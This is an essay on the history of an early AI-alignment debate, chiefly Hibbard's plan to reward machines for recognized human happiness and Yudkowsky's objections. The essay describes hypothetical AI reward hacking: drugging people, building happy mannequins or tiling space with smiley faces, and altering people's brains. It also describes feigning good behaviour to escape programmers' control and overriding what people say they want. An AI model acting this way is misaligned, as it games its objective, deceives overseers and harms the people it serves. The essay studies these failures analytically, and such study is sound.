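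Part of the unpublished theory appeared later. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* describes an agent that represents itself as a computation which may be correlated with others, and which therefore cooperates with a similar agent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), including Yudkowsky, studied the same game between programs that can read each other's code. Neither result concerns the critical string. Goertzel also addressed ethics apart from his experiments. His essay *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), finished a year after the argument, discusses the ethics of a future shaped by superintelligent machines and how to create an AI that respects what people want.

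### What reached SL4

Yudkowsky was more open about the gaps in his theory three months later. On 10 May 2003 he sent a long reply to Hibbard, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003), to both the AGI list and SL4. The reply did not mention AIXI, but in it he admitted that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete and that it was alarming not to have a full specification. He also said he could write no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. For Goertzel, this meant there was no safe procedure he could adopt from Yudkowsky, even if he wanted one.

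AIXI came up on SL4 on 22 October 2004, in a message whose subject line still carried the AGI list's tag. In *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) was discussing the Gödel machine with Dai. Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA had designed this program to rewrite its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew how to write the necessary proofs. A shortcut that usually works may be well worth having, but to prove that it is, a program must reason formally about probability, and he knew of no system that could do so.

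Dai raised a different problem, that the builders might define the machine's utility function carelessly. He did not see how anyone could define one safely for a general AI, and he called this a problem the Gödel machine had inherited from AIXI. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the whole problem of Friendly AI, but thought it hardly fair to hold it against Schmidhuber unless Schmidhuber was planning to build a Gödel machine.

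## Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness, 2001 to 2003

Dai did not see how anyone could safely define a goal for a general AI, but Hibbard had proposed one three years earlier. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to build machines that are rewarded for human happiness and detect it in people's faces, voices and body language. The article, a short column for computer graphics specialists, condensed *Götterdämmerung*, an online draft of his 2002 book. Between December 2002 and May 2003, he defended the idea on SL4 and the AGI list against Yudkowsky, who thought such a machine would kill everyone.

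### A reward learned from faces and voices

Hibbard began with the laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, the first of which forbids them to harm people. He objected that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He worried about a super-intelligent lawyer searching for loopholes in the laws meant to restrain it. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, a conference paper from 2002, he added that human judges would be no help, because the machines' problems would be too complex for them.

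Hibbard preferred to control the machines' values. Animals learn to repeat behaviour that brings rewards such as food and to avoid behaviour that brings pain. Hibbard called the built-in values behind this learning emotions, and he planned to give machines theirs in two stages. First, engineers would build fairly simple machines that learn to tell happy people from unhappy ones. Then they would use the trained recognizer to reward far more capable machines, so that human happiness reinforces their behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. The capable machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards, perhaps along with measures of health and wealth.

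Hibbard saw that a machine that maximizes average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. If three people have happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 when the third person dies. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother, who values each of her children and attends to whichever one needs her. But he gave no formula for this, and a machine needs some way to compare the actions it can choose between. Adding up the levels removes the incentive to let the third person die, since the total falls from 18 to 17. However, a total also rises with every extra happy face, and one of Yudkowsky's later objections was based on this.

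Hibbard wanted the machine to have no values in its own interest. He worried that a machine that loved people might force its company on them, so he suggested rewarding it only when people wanted it around. He expected it to acquire some interests of its own while serving people, such as improving its predictions, but he considered these safe because they would remain subordinate to human interests.

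### How close Hibbard was to Hutter

Hibbard saw intelligence as reinforcement learning that works in very general circumstances. He told the SL4 mailing list in May 2003 that he based this view on what is known about human brains and on Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the Solomonoff prior. An ideal machine of this kind, which is nearly AIXI described in words, predicts its world by Solomonoff induction and then acts to get the most future reward. Its only fault is inefficiency.

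Hutter's AIXI receives its reward as a number from outside, whereas Hibbard's machine computes its reward from what it sees and hears. If $h$ is the recognizer and $o_k$ is the observation in cycle $k$, Hibbard's reward is $r_k = h(o_k)$, which can be used in AIXI's formula without changing the rest. Hibbard did not write down this combination, but it is useful for checking his claims about what a sufficiently intelligent machine would do.

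Hibbard's main claim concerned credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier act earned a later reward. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the fatal mistake on move 12. Neuroscientists had identified a mechanism in animal brains that solves the problem when the reward follows soon and predictably. Hibbard thought that consciousness evolved to handle longer delays by simulating events. A player who imagines the game can think of the mistake and its result within seconds of each other, which lets the brain's simple mechanism connect them. On this view, planning and reasoning grow out of reinforcement learning.

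Goertzel posted the book's main theses to SL4 in October 2002. James Rogers, who also had doubts about Hutter's assumptions, thought Hibbard had a confused model of intelligence. But he liked the idea of basing a machine's goals on something external, like human happiness, because he expected this to produce less chaotic results than animal-style emotions would.

### Would the machine keep its values?

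Yudkowsky's first objection, in December 2002, was that in a machine able to rewrite itself, a simple goal system running on reward and punishment would "short out" almost at once. For example, rewards might have taught a machine to please its teachers, while later rewards would teach it to please strangers instead. The machine judges every plan by its current goal. If it leaves the reward system running, it will later neglect its teachers, so deleting the system serves its current goal better. Its goals then stay as they were when it deleted the system.

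Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky seemed to be imagining a crude learner that did not simulate the world. Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed a simulation all along, one good enough for the learner to invent new behaviour and write programs. He said he did not see what difference credit assignment made.

Yudkowsky had in mind a machine whose rewards rewrite its goals, whereas in Hibbard's machine the built-in reward is the goal, and learning changes only the machine's beliefs about how to obtain it, as in AIXI. Such a machine has no reason to switch off its learning, because better beliefs bring more reward. Hibbard came close to saying this the next day, when he wrote that the system would predict how each change to itself would affect its values and reject the harmful ones, which would lock it into serving human happiness. He wrote that no sane mother would modify her brain so that she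 no longer loved her children. He found it interesting that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection, that the values might drift.

A lock of this kind also preserves mistakes. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from a philosophical error by its programmers. Hibbard replied that getting what he wants makes him happy. This is often true, but people also want things whose outcome they will never learn, such as the safety of their descendants, and a camera pointed at their faces could not detect whether they got them. Hibbard also said that every design faces such errors. He thought the real danger would come when a machine knew billions of people well enough to dominate any public debate, and he advised approaching that point slowly.

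### The critique of May 2003

On 9 May 2003, Hibbard made four complaints about the Singularity Institute's published theory in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). Two concerned missing definitions. The guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Their definition of friendliness also required an AI to know most people well enough to separate what all human minds share from what varies between individuals. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could do that, and that until one existed, the programmers would choose the values that guided the AI's learning. He expected wealthy organizations to fill both gaps to suit themselves.

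In reply, Yudkowsky admitted that his theory was incomplete. He wrote that to finish it, he would have to describe all of it in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it knows how to perform. He did not want a young AI to act in the real world at all, but thought that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own. Hibbard agreed that young AIs should have limited senses and powers, but pointed out that an AI could hardly learn what people have in common without access to many of them.

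Hibbard also objected to the institute's theory of intelligence. It relied on Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in. Hibbard thought this was insufficient without sensory experience and reinforcement, and he held that reasoning emerges from reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky said that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard answered that he had never proposed any such thing, and that learning came before reasoning in the evolution of brains.

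AIXI's definition partly supports both Hibbard and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was right that the weighted sum over programs is Bayesian and that, once AIXI has a reward to maximize, it can work out which actions lead to reward without separate machinery for reinforcement. But the probabilities don't determine AIXI's goal, because the reward is a separate term in the formula.

Hibbard made this second point best in reply to Durant Schoon, a list member who defended the institute. Schoon wanted an AI that understands why its values are good, so that it can reconstruct them if something corrupts them. Hibbard answered that "values can only be derived from other values". An AI needs a standard to judge one set of values better than another, and that standard must already be among its values. He concluded that designers should control the machine's base values and leave its thoughts alone, apart from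 making sure that its model of the world was accurate and its teachers were well-adjusted people.

In December Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard that programmers would have to copy morality from people, because human altruism came from very specific evolutionary pressures, including social animals' need to argue about one another's motives. Hibbard expected machines that valued human happiness to develop morals by interacting with people. The machines might well learn what people consider moral, but they would not necessarily act on it when another course brought more reward.

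### Who would choose the reward

Hibbard's first complaint was that the institute ignored politics. Hibbard thought a lone researcher might make the breakthrough, but he expected the dangerous machines to run on computers costing $5 billion rather than $5,000, and their owners would choose the rewards. Companies would reward the machines for profit, and governments would reward them for political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could force the owners to protect everyone's interests, as earlier movements had done with cars and household chemicals.

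Yudkowsky answered that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that an owner who tried to build a selfish AI would fail, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said", and that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones. This last point is weak, because being able to build a fair AI does not give anyone a motive to build one. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that a person capable of learning to do this would use the skill for something so mean, but he offered no evidence for that belief.

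He also listed six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all. One was that AI improves gradually, at about the same rate for everyone. Another was that government workers can tell whether a design is safe by looking at it. Hibbard denied holding several of the six, but he did defend inspection, citing the regulation of nuclear plants. Goertzel thought the two disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would advance. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and a very rapid rise in intelligence, which would give voters time to react. Hibbard granted that if the rise came too quickly, regulation would be too late.

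Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation in enough detail to enforce, saying that no advocate of regulation had managed this so far. Hibbard produced a draft on 29 May. It required any machine that learns and can perform at least $N$ operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial reward. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that $N$ should be about $10^{15}$, which was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer centre he gave as an example. Weather models would mostly be exempt because they don't learn.

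Hibbard proposed a strict version of enforcement and a milder one. Under the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate, police would recruit informers among outlaw designers, and treaties would extend the controls abroad. The milder version would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation and that professionals would have to refine his proposals.

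It was a serious answer to the challenge, at least on enforcement, because few factories make advanced chips and large computing centres are hard to hide. The clause about the reward was riskier because it would have required every powerful learning machine to use the same kind of recognizer, so a basic flaw in the idea would have been built into all of them.

Yudkowsky replied less than two hours later that he had found a fatal one. He took the draft as proof of what happens when democratic institutions deal with matters they don't understand, and wrote that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. He later compared the institute's attitude to that of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

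The political problem remained despite the flaw. Yudkowsky himself saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on a builder who opposed it, and a safe design does not protect anyone from a rival who ignores it. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, sent in May 2006, Hibbard asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone but a government enforce its design?

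### Drugs and mannequins

Yudkowsky pointed out a flaw in the recognizer. A machine could satisfy the draft rule by giving people "euphoride", an imaginary drug that causes euphoria, or by building quintillions of microscopic mannequins whose faces, voices and movements the recognizer would classify as happy. The machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

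Hibbard replied the next day that only a tight loop of stimulus and response would behave like this, and that such a loop has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine, he argued, uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour, which is how it solves the credit-assignment problem. Its model would connect human happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, worthwhile work and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger, abuse and drug addiction. It would use this model to promote long-term happiness. He had already told Schoon, who feared an invasion of "bliss-bots", that drugs give people only short-term happiness and that an intelligent AI would learn this.

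Hibbard argued that a baby develops in the same way. It first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and as it learns, these become connected to a rich set of values about her. He also gave himself as an example, saying that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world gave him no reason to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

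In an invented example, the recognizer scores one person each year, and the machine is meant to maximize the total over ten years.

| Treatment | Year 1 | Each later year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drug | 10 | 2 | 28 |
| Good life | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| Perfect drug | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A machine that considers only the first year chooses the ordinary drug over the good life. One that considers all ten years rejects the drug because addiction lowers the later scores, so Hibbard's answer works in this case. But foresight rules out only tricks that eventually lower the score, so the far-sighted machine still chooses the perfect drug over both. If the machine adds the scores together, mannequins do even better, since a million of them scoring 10 a year each would earn 100 million in ten years.

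AIXI, whose credit assignment leaves nothing to improve, shows this if Hibbard's recognizer supplies its reward. It could know that mannequins have no families, friends or feelings. That knowledge would improve its predictions of what the recognizer will report, but the formula still ranks actions by the reports. Hibbard's reply therefore does not meet the objection. It describes a machine that is better at maximizing the same signal. (Whether AIXI would also interfere with the source of its reward is a further question.)

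Hibbard had twice come close to conceding this. In December he wrote that solving credit assignment "merely" lets a system predict how its behaviour will affect its values. Three days before the mannequin objection, he wrote that a machine devoted to human happiness could still be far more intelligent than people, because values and intelligence are independent. If they are independent, greater intelligence gives a machine no reason to prefer real people to mannequins. His marriage example doesn't help his case either, because a man who rejects the tape recording cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. The proposal needed a machine that cares about people in this way, but Hibbard did not explain how a fixed recognizer would produce one.

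Hibbard's stronger reply was that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any grounded definition of values, meaning one that ties them to something a machine can observe. This is largely right, because a sufficiently powerful machine may be able to fake whatever its sensors are supposed to detect. The institute's own goal avoided the objection only because nobody had yet defined it in terms of anything observable, and Hibbard thought that powerful people would exploit the vagueness. Yudkowsky had no finished alternative in 2003, but the lack of one did not make Hibbard's machine any safer.

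Yudkowsky added that if he believed in passing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's reinforcement architecture as invariably fatal. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. By June 2006, when the two were arguing about smiling faces, Hibbard (2006) no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of emotions, but he still wanted long-term human happiness to be the basic reward.

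## The dispute over smiling faces, 2006 to 2012

Three years after the argument over mannequins, Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard's proposal, this time in a text for publication. In early June 2006 he sent several mailing lists drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. One chapter was about AI, and Yudkowsky wanted it to replace *Creating Friendly AI* as the standard introduction to his subject. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan to hard-wire a trained recognizer of happiness into more intelligent machines. He also told the story of a neural network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days. He asked whether Hibbard's recognizer might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person, and whether a superintelligence with that recognizer as its goal would tile the galaxy with microscopic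 smiley faces.

### Did the tank story happen?

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers until the program's answers match a set of labelled examples. In Yudkowsky's fullest version of the story, researchers working for the US Army had 100 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 100 of forest without. They trained a network on half of each set, and it labelled all the remaining photographs correctly. But it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy weather from sunny weather.

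The remaining photographs did not reveal the problem because they had the same flaw. Testing a network on new examples shows whether it has merely memorized the old ones. But if tanks and clouds always appear together, the test cannot show which one the network is using.

The story is probably a legend. Gwern Branwen, a writer who collected dozens of retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, traced it in print to 1992, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told it and called it a legend. Branwen found no first-hand report, and the retellings differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or the development of the film.

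Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford ran a real project of this kind in 1962 and 1963, building a simple network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal remembered that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The group's preliminary studies described a processing step that removed overall brightness from the pictures, which would have made the famous mistake unlikely.

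The computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that the tank story came from him. About fifty years earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles on a tank-detecting network, he had suggested in a question from the audience that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Yudkowsky posted the email under *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a LessWrong post that asked for real cases of the problem. Branwen thinks Fredkin's question grew into the story over the years, and there is no sign that anyone ever tested whether Fredkin was right.

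Yudkowsky warned readers of the published chapter that the story might not be true, but his argument did not depend on it. The mistake it describes is fairly common. In a comment on the same LessWrong post, a dog owner described teaching a dog to roll over in two short sessions on the floor. For the third session the owner sat in a chair, and the dog shuffled sideways into a wall and fell over. It had learned to point its head at its owner's lap and move to the right until it flipped, which on the floor had looked exactly like the intended trick.

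### Hibbard's complaints and Yudkowsky's answer

On 5 June, Hibbard sent Yudkowsky three complaints about the draft. He said he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's, so their failure was not evidence against his proposal. He also wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could build a recognizer more accurate than any person, and that a picture of a smiley face would certainly not fool it.

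Hibbard had also changed his design in a 2004 paper, replacing the fixed recognizer with two layers that never stop learning. The first layer learns to recognize people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. The second learns how to act, and is rewarded for human happiness as the first layer currently defines it. He thought this design was safer in a world that intelligent machines were quickly changing.

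In *Reply to AIRisk*, posted on his website, Hibbard (2006) turned the second complaint into a charge that Yudkowsky had contradicted himself. He wrote that Yudkowsky's imaginary AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one. He added that this showed Yudkowsky's "preference for drama over reason".

Yudkowsky answered the first message on 6 June. He explained that the editors had asked him to quote specific people, and that Hibbard had published his views in a journal, while most others with similar views had expressed them only in conversation or quick emails. Yudkowsky would have liked to show a similar problem in AIXI, whose author could not escape a criticism by promising a different algorithm. But AIXI would have taken too much space to explain, and in his experience most AI academics had trouble understanding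 it.

He thought Hibbard was making this kind of escape, since Hibbard had named no algorithm that avoided the problem. He argued that the smiley faces look stupid only to someone who compares them with what the programmers wanted. The AI *is* the program, so there is no separate AI to read the program and hand it back if it seems wrong. While the AI is young, it cannot make microscopic faces, so nothing prompts anyone to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, its programmers' frowns count for very little against an enormous number of tiny smiles.

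### Six conditions for a fair test

The next day, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to say which failure he was predicting. If reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, there was nothing to fear from it. If it could, Yudkowsky should show how an intelligent machine of this kind would become unfriendly, without giving it a recognizer that no intelligent machine would have. Hibbard said he now repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure that it would inevitably end badly. He then set six conditions for a fair scenario:

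- The machine recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as people change.
- It counts the dead as maximally unhappy.
- It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to change the number of people.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It has a model of what makes each person happy in the long term.
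- It has a model of how people affect one another's happiness.

The second condition removes the incentive to raise the average by letting unhappy people die. For three people with happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, the average falls from 6 to about 5.7 if the third person dies and counts as 0.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, thought that the conditions Hibbard had sent Yudkowsky still failed at once, because the machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and keep them switched on. Hibbard answered that he meant long-term life satisfaction, which includes love, meaningful work and good conversation. He argued that nobody would see such satisfaction in a person whose pleasure centres were always active, and that the machine would agree. He asked why it would do something that Powell could clearly see people would not want.

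Powell replied that a person cares about what people say they want, while Hibbard's AI would care only about what makes them happy. Hibbard responded that people express their emotions largely through what they say, so the machine would take their words into account. But it would use those words only as evidence about their happiness, and nothing in the six conditions would stop it from overriding what they said if it could get a higher score that way.

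### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, since any program can tell two digital pictures apart if a single pixel differs. But deciding whether the smiley face belongs with the examples of happiness requires information that is not in the picture.

He imagined an AI whose training examples are three human smiles, which count as happiness, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, which don't. After becoming a superintelligence, the AI comes across galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all fifteen training examples, and so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces. More computing power does not help, because the examples would not distinguish between the two rules even for a network the size of a planet.

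Yudkowsky thought the two-layer design only moved the problem. If agreement from people rewards the machine's definition of happiness, the machine can make things it classifies as agreement, such as microscopic speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" He compared the six conditions to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He offered to mention the 2004 design in a footnote and link to Hibbard's reply, but kept the 2001 quotation because he had found nothing as clear in the later paper.

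Three days later, Hibbard told Yudkowsky that people constantly rely on agreement about categories to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do, and hardly anyone thinks a smiley face is a human being. He did not believe anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, so he thought a design that made friendliness more likely was about the best anyone could do.

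Hibbard has a good case about classification. Fifteen pictures are very few, and one smiley face marked as a wrong answer would have eliminated the bad rule. A machine that keeps asking people will encounter many such cases. The weakness of the 2004 design is that the machine also decides whom to ask. Suppose its recognizer mistakes 101 talking loudspeakers for people in a town of 100. The loudspeakers then outnumber the people, and if they signal approval of the mistake, that feedback reinforces it. The layer that chooses actions would also have an incentive to build the loudspeakers if their approval made happiness easier to produce.

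### "Magical Categories"

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute on 24 August 2008 in *Magical Categories*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He used the term for a simple word, such as "happy" or "good", that a designer expects to teach an AI by example and then relies on to specify everything the AI is supposed to do.

He began by counting the categories that fit a given set of examples. If a picture has two pixels, each black or white, there are four possible pictures and $2^4 = 16$ ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. After a teacher has labelled three of the pictures, two ways remain, and they disagree about the fourth. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible pictures and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to divide them. Any realistic number of examples would still leave an enormous number of these. The learner must already prefer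 some rules to others, and the programmers can't be sure that it prefers the ones they have in mind.

AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, and one reader proposed simplicity as the general answer. Another asked whether "tank" or "cloudy" was the simpler category, and pointed out that anti-tank infantry and a solar power company would want different answers from the same photographs. The tank story is a bad case for simplicity, because a program that adds up pixel brightness is much shorter than one that recognizes tanks.

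Yudkowsky argued that moral categories are especially hard to teach because people keep working out where the boundaries are. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long court battle. Someone could show an AI pictures of every living and dead person in ancient Greece without teaching it whether switching off her life support was murder. No ancient Greek had faced that question, so the answer would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

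Near the end of the post, he also objected that even if Hibbard taught the machine exactly which human facial expressions are smiles, it would behave well just as long as pleasing its programmers was the only way it could get smiles. Later it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them. A commenter thought that even its early good behaviour would be mostly deception, since it could get far more smiles by escaping its programmers' control than by pleasing them.

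Another commenter thought Hibbard should have expected this from human behaviour. People carry photographs of their families, drink diet soda and watch television comedies about groups of friends. They enjoy these things even though they know that the photograph is not a child, the drink contains no fruit and the actors are not their friends.

### Legg's reply

Legg agreed in the comments that maximizing happy faces was a bad goal, because it was too shallow to reflect what the designers really wanted. But he regarded the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions as perhaps the key to intelligence, and gave AIXI as an example. He thought a superintelligent machine might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused faces with happy people.

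Legg blamed the tank network's failure on a small, biased set of examples. He thought a machine with vast amounts of information from many sources would avoid such mistakes and form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, even though people cannot define these things well. He suspected that making these the machine's goals would then not be very hard, since researchers could open up its "brain" and find the models.

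Yudkowsky replied that whether an abstraction is good depends on what someone wants to do with it. Poisons, for example, have no common chemistry and are grouped by their effect on the human body. He argued that right actions likewise share only their relation to human morality, which is itself a very complicated machine. Legg answered that he had never seen hemlock and knew it was poisonous only from the story that it killed Socrates, and that if he could learn this from a story, a superintelligent machine could too.

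They came closest to agreement on prediction. Yudkowsky accepted that the machine would learn what people believe about right and wrong. But he doubted that it would ever try to predict what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a long time to think.

Legg answered that people are surrounded by moral talk in soap operas, politics and a friend's phone call about a broken relationship. He argued that much of what people do is impossible to explain without understanding morality, so any machine operating among them would have a reason to learn it, whether its goal was to take them to paradise or to eliminate them. He added that how morality might develop in the future was important but beyond the point he was making.

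Yudkowsky then gave the example of Bob, who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. Anyone who wants to predict or manipulate Bob needs to know what he believes, but not whether the diamond is really there. In the same way, he argued, an unfriendly machine would study people's moral beliefs but not what is really right. Legg had already warned other readers that a machine that modelled human ethics well would not necessarily adopt them as its goal.

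### A good recognizer can still set a bad goal

That warning separates the question of whether a machine can know what people mean by happiness from the question of whether this knowledge will determine what it tries to achieve. The argument about smiley faces had mixed the two. Hibbard's charge of contradiction assumed that a machine that can tell a person from a picture will act on the difference. Yudkowsky encouraged the confusion when he wrote in 2008 that the real problem of Friendly AI was one of communication, which made it sound as if the machine would go wrong through misunderstanding.

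Suppose the recognizer is fairly good, scoring a real smile 0.9 and a microscopic image of a smile 0.6, so that it ranks every real smile above every image. The machine's goal is to maximize the total score.

| What the machine produces | Number | Score each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling people | $8 \times 10^9$ | 0.9 | $7.2 \times 10^9$ |
| Microscopic images | $10^{20}$ | 0.6 | $6 \times 10^{19}$ |

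The images' total score is more than eight billion times that of the whole human population. This machine can distinguish people from pictures, so the contradiction Hibbard saw does not arise. For people to score higher in total, the recognizer would have to give each image less than about $7 \times 10^{-11}$, and score just as low every other object the machine might make that takes few resources to make.

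Hibbard's third condition allows averaging, which prevents the tiling. Adding $10^{20}$ images to eight billion people would lower the average score from 0.9 to almost exactly 0.6, so the machine would not make the images. But it could still raise the average to 1.0 by altering people's faces or brains until everyone got the maximum score.

Under Hibbard's 2001 plan, the machine's goal is fixed by what the recognizer has learned when the engineers connect it to the reward. The machine may later come to understand happiness far better, but this improves its predictions and does not change its goal. The 2004 design removes this limit by letting the recognizer keep learning, but the machine can still influence the people from whom the recognizer learns.

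### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

In September 2012, Hibbard admitted a mistake close to the one in the averaging example. He wrote in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that an AI with his proposed reward would modify people so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He said the idea in his 2001 article had reappeared in his 2004 and 2008 papers, so the admission also covers the two-layer design. He called the error a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which Hutter had discussed in his 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in a 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*.

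He still maintained that his 2006 reply had shown the claim about smiley faces to be wrong, but he now called the argument moot because he had admitted what he considered the true error. Yet Yudkowsky had made nearly the same objection as Hutter and Dewey, first in 2003 with his example of a euphoria drug and again in 2008 with the permanent smiles, though the smiley faces had drawn attention away from this better argument.

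By then Hibbard had a different proposal. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he suggested that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from everything it has observed, and then calculate its utility from the state of the modelled world. For example, if a machine meant to keep a greenhouse warm is rewarded according to the thermometer reading, it can hold a flame to the thermometer. If its utility depends on its model of the greenhouse, the flame does not help, because the model will show a hot thermometer in a cold greenhouse. Hibbard was responding partly to work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on agents that can falsify their own observations.

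This gives the machine's knowledge a direct role in its goal, which Hibbard's earlier designs had not done. But the designers still have to specify, before the machine has learned its model, which structures in that model are people and what it means for them to be satisfied. An accurate model also does not fix the error that Hibbard admitted in September. If the machine alters people's brains to make them easier to satisfy, they really will be satisfied, and the model will show that. To rule this out, the utility function must evaluate the future by the values people have before the machine changes them.

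Hibbard discussed these questions in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, between April and July 2012. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also learn human values. Human values are part of the world, he said, so AIXI's model of the world includes them. Muehlhauser largely agreed that such a machine could learn them, but answered that capability does not imply motivation. He thought getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them would be like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

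Hibbard compared values to language. Linguists had spent generations writing rules for language, but programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real text worked better, and he expected statistical learning to work better for values too. He also argued that precision mattered less than Muehlhauser thought. Every reasonable person, he reasoned, gives human extinction the worst possible value, so an AI that combined people's values in any of several imperfect ways would still avoid it.

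Muehlhauser replied that many people believe in fates worse than death, and that some philosophers would welcome a painless end to humanity because it would end suffering. He added that an AI might prevent extinction by keeping people in zoos, and that its designers would still have to define what counts as a human. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution. He remained more worried about an AI that knew the values of its rich and powerful owners very accurately and served only them.

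### What language models have changed

In 2012 neither of them could test how well a machine would learn human values. Language models have since made such tests possible. They learn from enormous amounts of human text, much as Hibbard expected, and developers usually train them further on people's ratings of their answers. In about 2024, readers resumed the dispute in the comments on *Magical Categories*. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes there as TurnTrout, asked a language model whether tiling the universe with smiley faces would be good, and its answer was no.

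A commenter in the same discussion concluded more broadly that simple little words now seemed to work, though the post had ridiculed designers who rely on them. The vast number of possible categories had turned out not to matter much, because neural networks tend to learn the ones that people use. Yudkowsky had also mocked the idea of teaching a program chess by training a neural network on winning and losing games. DeepMind later trained a network on the similar problem of Go, and without looking ahead, the network won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source Go program.

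Paul Crowley, another commenter, replied that Yudkowsky would have predicted Turner's result, because training rewards a language model for answers that people rate highly, and so it gives the answer they want to hear. Others who defend Yudkowsky say he always expected advanced AI to understand human values and worried that it would not care about them. The critics answer that this doesn't fit the 2008 post, in which he described "good" as a category that no training data could fully convey. They add that "answers people rate highly" is itself a complicated human category, and that the models have learned it from examples.

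On whether machines can learn what people mean, Hibbard and Legg were closer to the truth than the post. The timing also matters, because language models learned a great deal about human values while people could still retrain them, so engineers could use that knowledge to set the goals of later machines, as Hibbard's plan required. Yudkowsky's claim is more defensible when applied to what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, because sensible answers to ordinary questions do not test that. Good answers also do not prove that a learned score is safe to maximize. A recognizer may be right about nearly everything people show it and still score a few things too highly, and a machine that maximizes the score is rewarded for finding them.

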